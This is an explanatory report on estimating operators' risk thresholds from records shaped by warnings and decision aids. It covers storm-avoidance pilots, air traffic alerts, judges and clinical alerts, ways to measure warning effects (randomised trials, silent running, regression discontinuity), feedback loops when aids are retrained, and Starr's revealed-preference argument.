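Operators may not always give warnings half weight. The dot images were equally likely to be either colour, and participants learned after each answer whether they were right, whereas pilots face rare hazards and seldom find out whether they judged them correctly. The shortfall also varies with the task. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance was furthest from ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports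 a larger shortfall than earlier studies had found with abstract images. People can also give a warning too much weight. Meyer, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, found that students in a simulated production task kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

The analyst can instead estimate the weight from the record by adding a term to the logistic model:

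$$P(\text{act})=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\operatorname{logit} p+w\ln L-\operatorname{logit} c]\big)$$

Now *p* is the risk according to the other evidence, and *L* is the likelihood ratio of the warning or of its absence. The weight *w* is 1 for an operator who uses the warning fully and 0 for one who ignores it. In the third row of the table, the switching points of 1.2% and 14% give a *w* of 0.5 and recover the true *c* of 5%.

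The model assumes that operators always weigh the warning against their own evidence. However, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, found that the best fit to their data was a mixture in which people sometimes shifted their criterion and sometimes deferred to the aid. Clear-cut cases can help to distinguish the two. A pilot who only shifts their criterion will almost never detour around an obviously harmless storm, even after a warning, whereas one who defers to 30% of warnings will detour around about 30% of such storms when warned. Those detours contain no information about the pilot's threshold, and an analyst who takes them as evidence of caution will set *c* too low.

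### Warnings that operators obey for their own sake

A pilot who ignores a warning and then damages the aircraft may have to face an inquiry. The warning has then changed what is at stake for the pilot as well as what the pilot knows. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this as an extra cost for mistakes that go against a recommendation. Let *F* be the cost of a needless action and *M* the cost of a missed hazard. If missing a hazard after a warning costs an extra Δ<sub>M</sub>, and acting needlessly without a warning costs an extra Δ<sub>F</sub>, the thresholds are

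$$c_{\text{warned}}=\frac{F}{F+M+\Delta_M}\qquad\qquad c_{\text{unwarned}}=\frac{F+\Delta_F}{F+\Delta_F+M}$$

With losses of 1 for a needless detour and 19 for damage, the pilot's threshold is 5%. If an inquiry is as bad for the pilot as the damage, Δ<sub>M</sub> is 19 and the threshold after a warning falls to 1/39, or 2.6%. If the airline questions detours it considers needless, adding 1 to the pilot's loss from each, the threshold without a warning rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. The pilot now has two risk thresholds, and an analyst who accounted perfectly for the information in the warning would still find both.

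A mistaken belief can produce the same behaviour. A pilot who fears no inquiry, but thinks the false alarm rate is 2.5% when it is really 5%, will assign a warning a likelihood ratio of 36 and so will also detour after a warning when the true risk is 2.6%. The estimate of *w* has the same weakness because the model treats *c* as constant, and the analyst cannot estimate a weight and two separate thresholds from two switching points. To tell the explanations apart, the analyst needs to know what operators believe about the warning, or needs cases where the recommendation changed but the information did not.

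Courts provide some evidence of this kind. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright separates this effect from that of the algorithm's predictions and attributes it to recommendations reducing a judge's liability for mistakes. In McLaughlin and Spiess's account, mistakes made against advice carry a larger penalty, whereas in Albright's, mistakes that follow advice carry a smaller one. Either would move the two thresholds apart.

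Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. An election does not make the recommendations more informative, so the information in them is unlikely to explain the change. A threshold learned from decisions made in the weeks before an election would partly measure public scrutiny.

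Researchers also look for *automation bias* by counting how often people abandon a correct first judgement after a wrong suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this measure in a study of pathologists. It requires a record of the first judgement, which flight tracks and most hospital files lack. It can also make sensible people look biased. In the storm example, a pilot with no strong evidence either way should detour after every warning, even though about 85% of those warnings are false. The same study cites a finding that less experienced doctors were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed. They may have been too deferential, but people whose own evidence is weak also have good reason to defer more often.

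### Discounting after false alarms

Only 5% of harmless storms set off the warning in the example, but harmless storms are so common that most warnings are false. Operators who notice this may respond less. Researchers describe such changes by distinguishing *compliance*, acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, carrying on when it is silent.

Some loss of compliance is correct. Suppose the designers make the storm warning more sensitive, so that it catches more hazards but gives more false alarms. A pilot with an unchanged threshold of 5% should respond like this:

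| | Original setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught | 90% | 98% |
| Harmless storms with a false alarm | 5% | 20% |
| Risk after a warning | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Risk without a warning | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| Likelihood ratio needed after a warning | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Likelihood ratio needed without one | 49.5 | 208 |

With the more sensitive setting, a warning alone no longer justifies a detour. Compliance falls and reliance rises, although the pilot's attitude to risk has not changed. An analyst who left out the warnings would see the threshold in warned cases rise from 0.29% to 1.1%, and might conclude that pilots had become careless. Records from before and after a change in an alarm's setting therefore need to be analysed separately.

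Wickens and Colcombe found this kind of loss of compliance in a simulation, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching for conflicts with other aircraft, helped by an alert that was right 75% of the time. In one experiment, the alert's errors were split evenly between misses and false alarms, while in another it gave four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but they detected conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a fairly high false alarm rate can be useful.

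Operators discount a warning too much only if they respond to it less than its accuracy justifies. This "cry-wolf" effect is not inevitable. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts from real operations at five US air traffic facilities. Although 47% were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond to it late. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the effect might be stronger with a less accurate alarm. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined a system in which experts judged 313 of the alerts, nearly all of them, to be false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% reported a higher workload and 38% said they were less aware of the traffic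 situation. Those answers do not show whether the controllers also changed the level of risk at which they stepped in.

Other behaviour can easily look like discounting. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, compared radar data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts. Controllers at high-altitude centres did not respond to 62% of the alerts, and those nearer airports did not respond to 44%. But about a third of the alerts were so brief that either the controller must already have dealt with the conflict or it must have resolved itself. When controllers did act on a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

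The 67% matters for anyone learning a threshold from such records, because an instruction given before an alert is an unwarned decision, even if the file lists it under that alert. An analyst who classed it as warned would credit the alert with evidence that the controller had found alone. Each decision should therefore have its own timestamp, and a warning should count only if it came before the decision.

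### Severe situations that never reach the record

Warnings also affect which decisions can be studied. If a forecast leads an airline to cancel a flight, its pilot never has to decide whether to fly through the storm. In the MIT avoidance models, a flight whose filed plan already goes round the storm produces no encounter to analyse.

This makes high thresholds hard to locate, because only detours put an upper limit on a threshold. If a pilot's threshold is 5% and early warnings remove nine-tenths of the cases above it, then by the sample-size formula the record must be about ten times as long to set an equally tight upper limit.

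The operators who remain may also be unusually bold, as in Boyd's data on light aircraft. Suppose half of the pilots have a threshold of 2% and half have one of 10%, and the forecast risk on a route is 5%. The cautious half change their plans before take-off. Everyone who reaches the storm flies on, so the analyst concludes that pilots accept a risk of 5%, even though half of them had already refused it.

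Severe cases without a warning are even rarer. Of 10,000 storms in the worked example, 100 are dangerous, and the system warns of 90 of them. That leaves 10 dangerous storms among the 9,415 without a warning. The estimate of the switching point for unwarned pilots depends on the few cases in which other evidence was strong enough to outweigh the lack of a warning, so even a large record may provide little information about it.

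Outcomes can also mislead. In the data of Allendoerfer and colleagues, none of the alerts that went without a response led to an operational error (a breach of the separation rules). This suggests that controllers were good at recognising harmless alerts, but it does not show that ignoring a random alert would be safe, because controllers probably responded to the dangerous ones. A log of alerts also omits some of the most cautious decisions, because the alert never sounds if a controller acts early enough.

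A better record would begin before the earliest warning and include every later chance to avoid the hazard. For a flight, that means the first route the airline considered, any cancellation or change of plan, and the pilot's choices in the air. Airlines may not keep all of this, in which case the threshold describes only flights that had already passed the earlier checks and should be labelled that way.

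### When warned behaviour is suitable evidence

Records of warned operators show what people do with the information they have. A study that took away pilots' weather radar might give a cleaner estimate of their caution, but few airline pilots fly without it. The misleading thresholds in the worked example are correct for predicting behaviour under the current warnings. If a traffic manager's software estimates risk from only the other evidence, it should predict that a pilot will turn at an estimated risk of 0.29% after a warning and 33% without one.

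The record is also suitable for designing an aid that will operate alongside the same warnings at the same settings. If the aid's risk estimate includes the warning, the designer can use the single threshold of 5%. If it doesn't, the aid needs both of the other figures and a signal showing whether a warning is active. The designer still has to decide whether to keep a threshold that fear of an inquiry has lowered.

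An aid that *replaces* the old warnings should be set at 5% on its own calibrated scale, provided that pilots' thresholds stay the same when the old system goes. They might not, since pilots who had relied on the old system's silence may start to look harder for themselves. A designer who learned only from the unwarned cases, about 94% of the storms on record, might set the new aid at 33%. But pilots could wait for such strong evidence only because the lack of an old warning was reassuring. Without the old system, an aid set at 33% would stay silent until the risk was more than six times what pilots accept. An aid set at the warned figure of 0.29% would call for detours at about a seventeenth of the risk that pilots accept.

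Designers can also count a warning twice. Suppose the new aid includes the old warning in its risk estimate but uses the 0.29% threshold, which came from an analysis that left the warning out. The warning then both raises the estimate and lowers the threshold, so the aid will advise a warned pilot to detour at a true risk of 0.3%. Pilots can make a similar mistake if the new aid merely repeats the old warning. A pilot who treats the two as independent will estimate the risk at 77%, when it is still 15.4%.

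A learned threshold may also be a copy of the old alarm's setting. If an alarm sounds at an estimated risk of 2% and pilots always obey it, an analyst who uses the same estimates will find a threshold of 2%, and would have found 4% if the alarm had been set to 4%. Even if the pilots obey because they have weighed a missed storm against a wasted detour, their obedience reveals little about their threshold. In the worked example, a pilot with no other evidence and any threshold between 0.11% and 15.4% would follow every warning and otherwise fly on. Such a pilot might consider a missed storm anything from 5.5 to 940 times as bad as a wasted detour.

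The old setting may not be a good one to copy, either. Sorkin and Woods showed that designers usually choose the setting that works best for the alarm alone, and that this is not the best for the alarm and operator together. Letting operators adjust the alarm does not remove the problem. Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the threshold of a fault detector in a simulated factory. The students knew how common faults were and the penalty for each error, but their settings were still not optimal. The settings were closest to optimal when the students could see how likely a fault was with and without an alarm.

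We can use Douer and Meyer's measure of human responsibility as a rough check on whether operators just copied the warnings. It is the share of the uncertainty (entropy) about an operator's actions that remains once we know what the aid indicated. If pilots detoured in 80% of the warned cases in the example and 0.5% of the others, the share would be 29%. A share near zero means the actions almost repeat the warnings, so the record adds little information about the operators' own thresholds. A high share doesn't prove that we can recover those thresholds, because inconsistent decisions also raise it.

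All these checks depend on a record of the warnings. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) collected a detailed one for *Managing the unexpected*. They had 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and logged which alarms sounded, which ones were acknowledged or silenced, and how quickly the operators acted. Some groups had a system that filtered out less important alarms, and one also had an AI adviser. Records from these groups should be pooled into one threshold estimate only if each is labelled with the support the operator had.

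Real plants store similar data, but Amazu and colleagues report that companies rarely analyse it and that the way they record it can make operators' behaviour hard to reconstruct. Reaction times are a particular problem. The simulator's clock started when the researchers caused the fault, but in a real plant the first recorded sign of trouble may be the alarm. An operator who noticed the fault earlier and was already deciding what to do would then look like one who responded quickly to the alarm.

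## How can the effect of warnings be measured and kept from feeding back?

To measure the effect of a warning, an analyst needs to compare similar cases that differ only in whether the operator was warned. Logs don't record what warned operators would have done without the warning, and a simple comparison of warned and unwarned decisions is misleading because storms that trigger warnings are more dangerous on average. Designers need the same comparison of similar cases when they retrain an aid, because an aid that learns from decisions it has influenced may partly copy its own earlier setting.

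### Withholding or varying warnings at random

In a randomised trial, the aid assesses every case, but chance determines whether the operator sees the result. The two groups of cases then have the same mix of risks, so the analyst can fit a logistic curve to each and measure how far the warning moves the switching point.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran such a trial with teams of social workers who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. In a random subset of 4,681 cases, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The teams had chosen different families to investigate, so measuring only the investigation rate would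 have missed the score's effect.

Warnings can also change decisions without improving outcomes. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021) reports a trial of 6,030 hospital patients, about half of whom had an alert appear in their records. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with an alert died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 20.9% of the others. According to Physician's Weekly, doctors who saw alerts ordered slightly more tests and kept fuller notes. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that alerts were associated with more specialist consultations, more dialysis and less worsening of the disease, but not with fewer deaths.

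A warning may not be useful, which weakens the usual ethical objection to these trials, that they deprive some people of a benefit. At the two non-teaching hospitals in the kidney trial, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, against 8.6% of those without. These hospitals had only 765 patients in the trial, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to test an alert before giving it to everyone.

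Some variations are still unacceptable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which describes an experiment in US college admissions, rules out deliberately showing decision makers the less favourable score for some applicants. The researchers chose at random which score to show. An airline could not withhold a warning of an obviously violent storm, but it could randomly set the alarm to trigger at a 2% risk on some flights and 3% on others. Only flights with a risk between those levels would be treated differently, and for a pilot whose threshold is in that range, neither choice loses much. These flights are also the most informative about the threshold.

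A trial can also vary a display of risk instead of an alarm. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* describes a trial with premature infants in which the only intervention was to show staff each infant's changing risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with no alarms, thresholds or required actions. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* reports that mortality was 8.1% with the display and 10.2% without it. A display like this suits threshold learning because the record contains the risk that staff saw, and staff have no alarm setting to copy.

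A trial can change what silence means, though. Take the earlier storm example, in which 1% of storms are dangerous, the system catches 90% of them, and the pilot detours at a risk of 5%. Suppose the trial withholds half of the warnings and the pilot knows this. Silence is then much less reassuring than usual:

| Warning system | Risk when no warning appears | Likelihood ratio the pilot needs to detour |
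|---|---|---|
| Always on | 0.11% | 49.5 |
| Half of warnings withheld | 0.57% | 9.2 |
| Switched off, and the pilot knows | 1% | 5.2 |

An analyst who treated the middle row as normal unwarned behaviour would expect far too many detours after the trial. Operators should therefore know whether the system is on, and the analyst should record what they were told.

### Separating compliance from the operator's own choice

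In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) describe an operator's response by what the operator would decide without a recommendation and whether the operator complies with one. They assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone toward the opposite decision. Suppose an airline randomly varies the advice it gives pilots on flights with the same estimated risk, and 20% detour when advised to fly on, 45% with no advice, and 70% when advised to detour.

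On this assumption, pilots would detour on 20% of the flights and fly on in 30%, whatever the advice. On the other half, they would follow the advice if they received any, and without it they would detour on half of those flights, bringing the total detour rate to 45%. The analyst needs this 45% to estimate the pilots' own threshold. The detour rates of 20% under "fly on" advice and 70% under "detour" advice show how far advice can move the pilots. If every flight received one of these two messages, the analyst would learn on how many flights pilots follow the advice, but not what they would have chosen on those flights without it.

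### When earlier warnings change later responses

Such calculations treat each decision separately, but people get used to an aid. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three ways earlier recommendations could affect a judge's later decisions. A judge who often sees recommendations may come to rely on them. One who sees many "high risk" labels may run out of capacity to act on them, and one who sees many errors may stop trusting the tool.

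Suppose a judge who has never seen advice would follow it in 20% of the cases where it conflicts with the judge's own view, and a judge who sees it in every case would follow it in 80%. Suppose also that following all the advice would raise the detention rate by 10 points. If a trial shows advice in a random half of each judge's cases, the judges follow it 50% of the time and the measured effect is 5 points. If the trial instead gives some judges advice in every case and others none, the measured effect is 8 points. A court planning to introduce the tool everywhere needs the second figure. When limited capacity is the main influence, showing advice in only some of each judge's cases makes the effect look too large instead.

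Raji and Liu applied their models to data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. They simulated several judges and varied how often each saw a score. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. The simulated responses came from the assumed models, so these figures show how large the problem could be but don't measure its size in the Wisconsin trial.

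The original researchers tested whether one case affected the next and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu object that the test shuffled the order of the cases but kept the judge's overall exposure at about half, so it could not detect an effect of that exposure.

Most trials do not address the issue at all. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They propose giving some operators the aid throughout, giving others no aid, and having the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. Suppose this produces the following results in the sixth month of a trial:

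| Pilots' experience of the aid | Dangerous storms avoided |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Using it for the first time | 85% |
| Had it throughout | 78% |
| Had it until now, then lost it | 62% |

The aid initially produces a gain of 15 points, but habituation reduces it by 7, leaving an overall gain of 8. Avoidance is 8 points lower among pilots who lose the aid than among those who never had it, which Wang and Baiocchi would call deskilling. An ordinary trial would detect the overall gain but not the fading benefit or the loss of skill. The pilots who lose the aid are also the most relevant group for a designer who plans to remove an old warning system, because their decisions show what pilots do without a system they relied on.

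With six periods, the staggered design has 12 groups, so it needs at least 12 pilots, and a useful trial would need far more. The design also assumes that pilots do not influence each other, which is doubtful if they fly in the same crews.

### Silent running

*Silent running* means operating an aid and recording its output without showing it to the operators. This shows how accurate the aid is in daily use and what operators do without its influence, so the analyst can estimate a threshold that the new aid has not affected. Any older warnings still in use will continue to affect the operators' decisions. Silent running cannot measure the effect of the new aid's warnings, because the operators do not receive them.

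A silent period can reveal serious faults. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. In development its AUC was 0.90, so it would rank a randomly chosen infant with the condition above a randomly chosen infant without it 90% of the time. In silent use the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

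Smaller losses in performance seem common. *DEPLOYR* reports that 12 models predicting laboratory results generally had an AUC several percentage points lower in a silent test than on past data. One likely reason was that some information in the hospital's database was not available when the models made their predictions. A threshold estimated from stored records can have the same fault, because the analyst may assume the operator had information that arrived after the decision.

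Silent running is safer than withholding an established warning, but it also creates an ethical problem if the aid detects a danger that the operator has missed. Staff who can see the output need a rule, agreed in advance, for when to warn the operator. The analyst should then exclude any decisions affected by these warnings from the record of unaided decisions. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found wide variation in how researchers run silent trials and a lack of clear guidance.

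### Recording the operator's judgement first

When nobody can withhold a warning, the operator can estimate the risk before seeing it. Suppose a pilot puts the risk of a storm at 2%, sees a warning with a likelihood ratio of 18, and raises the estimate to 8%. Bayes' rule would have raised it to 27%. On the log-odds scale, the pilot's estimate moved half as far as it should have, so the weight *w* in the earlier model is 0.5. If the pilot then detours, the threshold is at most 8% on the pilot's own scale.

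Unlike the final actions alone, the two estimates can also show whether a pilot gives the warning the wrong weight or revises the risk correctly but fears an inquiry. The method depends on people expressing risk in numbers, which they often do poorly, so the analyst should check each operator's estimates against outcomes where possible.

A plain yes-or-no judgement is also useful. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define *reliance* as the share of disagreements between a person and an aid in which the person follows the aid. They compare the person with an ideal decision maker who has the same information, and divide the person's shortfall into *reliance loss*, from following the aid too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, from following it in the wrong cases.

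Suppose a pilot and an aid disagree about 100 flights. Following the aid would be better on 60 of them and following the pilot's own judgement on the other 40, and each wrong choice loses 1 unit. The pilot follows the aid on 40 flights, of which 25 are among the 60. The total loss is 50 units, because the pilot wrongly rejected the aid 35 times and wrongly followed it 15 times. If all 40 of those flights had been among the 60, the pilot would still have lost 20 units. Those 20 are reliance loss, and the other 30 are discrimination loss. Telling this pilot to trust the aid more would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller part. Always following the aid would have lost 40 units, 10 fewer than the pilot lost by choosing when to follow it.

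Researchers set the penalty for each error in an experiment but have to infer it from a real record, where a different threshold can look like poor use of advice. Suppose an aid warns at a 5% risk and a well-informed pilot has a threshold of 1%. The pilot will detour without a warning whenever the risk is between 1% and 5%. These detours look like mistakes if the analyst assumes that a missed storm is 19 times as bad as a wasted detour, but they are correct if the pilot considers it 99 times as bad. The analyst should therefore recalculate the loss over a range of ratios. If the loss disappears at a plausible ratio, the pilot probably has a different threshold. A loss that remains at every plausible ratio suggests poor use of the advice.

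Asking operators for a judgement before showing them the warning takes time, so it is unsuitable for a driver with two seconds to brake. It may also change the behaviour it measures, because people who must commit to a judgement first may think harder. In that case, the results apply to aids that ask first, but not to aids that show the warning immediately.

### Cases just above and below the alarm setting

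If an alarm sounds at an estimated risk of 2%, flights at 1.9% and 2.1% are nearly identical except for the alarm. If pilots detour on 30% of the first group and 55% of the second, the alarm raises the detour rate by about 25 percentage points. Statisticians call this comparison a *regression discontinuity*. It requires no warnings to be withheld, but it measures the effect only near 2%, and a pilot might react differently to an alarm at 10%. The jump will appear wherever the designer sets the alarm, so its location is not the pilots' own risk threshold.

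The comparison fails if people can influence which side of the line a case falls on. For example, air traffic controllers often act before an alert, so the cases that reach the alert setting are partly those that controllers left alone. The comparison also fails if something else changes at the same level, such as an airline rule that requires a second opinion above 2%.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that used this design in Wisconsin schools and found that early-warning scores had small effects on students' success. The study lacked data on what schools did after a warning, so it could not show whether staff had ignored the scores or had responded in ways that did not help.

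### Before and after a system arrives

Comparing the periods before and after a system is introduced is the easiest method but also the weakest, because other things change in the meantime, including the weather, the staff and the rules. Research on kidney alerts shows how misleading studies without random assignment can be. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies found that patients did better with alerts, while three randomised trials found less benefit and possibly some harm.

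Better record-keeping could account for some of this difference. The alerts led doctors to document kidney injury more often. If doctors had previously recorded only the severe cases, patients with a recorded injury would be less ill on average after the alerts were introduced, and would seem to recover better even if their treatment had not changed. A storm-warning system could similarly lead pilots to report more of the mild turbulence they meet, which would make the average report less severe even if they flew no differently.

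The second period also needs to be long enough to show whether the effect lasts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their earlier practice. A comparison that ended after a few months would have overstated the lasting effect. If several airports introduce a system on different dates, an analyst can compare those that have it with those still waiting, which removes changes common to all of them. Choosing the dates at random makes this a randomised experiment.

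### What the log must contain

All these designs depend on details that ordinary records often omit:

| What to record | What it allows the analyst to do |
|---|---|
| The warning, whether the operator saw it or not | Compare shown warnings with hidden ones |
| The time it reached the operator, and the time of the decision | Avoid counting earlier decisions as responses |
| The aid's version, alarm setting and risk estimate | Separate periods with different settings and find cases just below the alarm |
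| The operator's options and what each would have cost | Exclude cases with no real choice |
| Any first judgement, and the final action | Measure how far the warning changed the decision |
| The outcome | Check the risk estimate and the value of the action |

A system may store only the warnings it displays, so warnings withheld from the comparison group can easily be lost. Wang and Baiocchi point out that the aid has to keep running silently on that group's cases. Without a record of the withheld warnings, the analyst would have to compare warned cases with all the others, including many that would never have set off a warning.

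Schechtman and colleagues studied a trial of college advising at Georgia State University, in which five advisers kept detailed logs of 5,269 meetings and chose their actions from a list of 20. The advisers could also see a computer's prediction of each student's academic risk, but the researchers did not have access to those past predictions or the details of the model. As a result, they could not estimate how an adviser's response changed with the predicted risk, though they could still test whether advisers used information beyond the students' recorded data.

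### When an aid learns from decisions it has influenced

Suppose a designer sets an aid's threshold, lets pilots use it for a year, infers a new threshold from their decisions and installs that in the aid. Let θ be the threshold the pilots would use without the aid and *t* the aid's current threshold. The pull *a* measures how closely pilots follow the aid, so that when its threshold moves by 1 point, theirs moves by *a* points. The analyst's method also adds a small constant bias *b*. The aid's next threshold is

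$$t'=(1-a)\,\theta+a\,t+b$$

Let θ be 5%, *a* be 0.8 and *b* be 0.5 percentage points. An aid that starts at the correct 5% moves to 5.5% after one round, then to 5.9% and 6.2%. It reaches 7.2% after ten rounds and settles at 7.5%. To find that level, set *t′* equal to *t*:

$$t=\theta+\frac{b}{1-a}=5+\frac{0.5}{0.2}=7.5$$

Each round adds only half a point of new bias, but most of the earlier bias returns through the pilots' decisions, so the final error is five times as large. With the threshold at 7.5% instead of 5%, the aid treats a missed storm as about 12 times as bad as a wasted detour, rather than 19 times, even though the pilots' own attitude has not changed. Such a bias is quite likely, since random error in the risk model was enough to make a 1% threshold look like 1.8% in an earlier example.

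The result depends heavily on the pull:

| Pull of the aid (*a*) | Where the threshold settles with *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 7.5% |
| 0.95 | 15% |
| 1 | Never settles, and rises by 0.5 points each round |

If pilots copy the aid completely and the method has no bias, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so *t′* always equals *t*. Any starting value then persists, and each round of data seems to confirm it.

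This is a case of *performative prediction*, in which a model changes the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts a default, and so helps cause the default. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it generates returns the same model. The 7.5% threshold is stable but wrong by 2.5 percentage points. A designer therefore can't conclude that the threshold matches the pilots' own just because retraining no longer changes it.

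*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a general model with the same form. Each outcome depends partly on a *stable signal*, which the model does not affect, and partly on the model's latest prediction. In the storm example, the stable part is (1 − *a*)θ + *b*, or 1.5 points, and the feedback strength is *a*. Hardt proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to recover the feedback strength. The threshold moved from 5% to 5.5% and then to 5.9%, so *a* is the ratio of the second step to the first, 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The designer can then calculate the final threshold of 7.5% without waiting for retraining to reach it.

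The calculation does not reveal the pilots' threshold, θ, because the stable part combines it with the bias. A θ of 7.5% with no bias would produce the same sequence as a θ of 5% with a bias of 0.5. To tell them apart, the designer needs evidence from outside the loop, such as decisions recorded during silent running. Hardt notes that the estimate of *a* no longer works if the signal or the feedback changes over time. An error of 0.2 points in one of the thresholds could also change the estimate of 0.8 drastically. Randomly varying the alarm setting would measure the pull more directly.

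Hardt's main result is more optimistic than the storm example. Even when the model's influence is much stronger than the stable signal, suitably adjusted retraining converges on the signal's direction. If clicks on a website depend 90% on how the site ranks its items and 10% on their quality, repeated retraining can eventually rank them by quality. But Hardt points out that this preserves only the ranking, not the absolute numbers, and a threshold is an absolute number. One of the adjustments is a penalty that shrinks the predictions. In the storm example, a penalty of 0.2 would move the final threshold from 7.5% to 3.75%, which would double the weight on a missed storm without changing how storms rank by danger.

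### Keeping the loop under control

Including decisions made without the aid in the retraining data can limit the feedback. If a quarter of the data comes from pilots who did not see the aid, the effective pull falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the threshold settles at 6.25%. If all of it does, the threshold settles at 5.5% and only the original bias remains. Hardt finds a similar effect in language models that learn from a mixture of human text and their own output. Models trained only on their own output never move closer to the human text, but any fixed share of new human text brings them closer each round.

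A small share of unaided decisions corrects the aid slowly. If pilots otherwise copy the aid completely, there is no bias, and 10% of decisions are unaided, an aid that starts at 10% will still be at about 6.7% after ten rounds. With a bias of 0.5 points, it settles at 10% and so never improves. Reducing the bias is therefore as important as collecting unaided decisions. Those decisions should also come from pilots who have not used the aid for long, since its influence may persist after they switch it off.

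The aid's risk estimates can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose a certain kind of storm harms 10% of the aircraft that enter it, and warnings lead 90% of pilots to detour. Only 1% of the flights planned through these storms are then harmed. If the designer retrains the risk model on all of those flights without recording the detours, it will estimate the risk of entering such a storm at 1%. An aid with a 5% threshold will stop warning, pilots will fly into the storms again, and the next retraining will restore the warnings. Fybish and Susnjak call such predictions self-negating and give the example of a hospital that prevents a readmission by acting on a forecast of it.

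A designer can avoid much of this by retraining the risk model and the threshold separately. The risk model needs regular updates as aircraft and forecasts change, with every protective action recorded. The threshold can stay fixed between deliberate reviews, which breaks the feedback loop. A review can then use decisions from silent running or a randomised trial instead of decisions pilots made while the aid was advising them.

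## Does what operators do show which risks are acceptable?

Silent running or a randomised trial can show what risk pilots accept when the aid isn't influencing them. A designer who sets the aid's risk threshold at that level also assumes pilots are right to accept it. The usual defence of this assumption is that experienced operators have had years to find a sensible balance between safety and cost. In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr made a similar argument about whole societies.

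### Starr's argument from accepted risks

Starr reasoned that society adjusts each technology by trial and error, so the risks it has settled on are close to the best balance of risk and benefit. This is the *revealed preference* approach to acceptable risk. If it works, a regulator can base the risk limit for a new technology on the risks people already run for similar benefits.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists three patterns that Starr found in accident statistics. The public seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. People seemed to judge other risks against the risk of death from disease. Accepted risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could have eight times the risk and still be accepted.

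Otway and Cohen refitted Starr's data and got different curves. For voluntary activities, the best-fitting power of benefit was 1.8, which means that doubling the benefit multiplies the accepted risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities it was about 6, which multiplies the risk by about 64, but that curve rested on only three points. Starr had also found the third-power pattern in miners' wages. That relationship became roughly linear when Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour they estimated miners earned for the work itself, apart from its danger. The benefit of electricity could be $1,000 or $100 per person, depending on how they calculated it.

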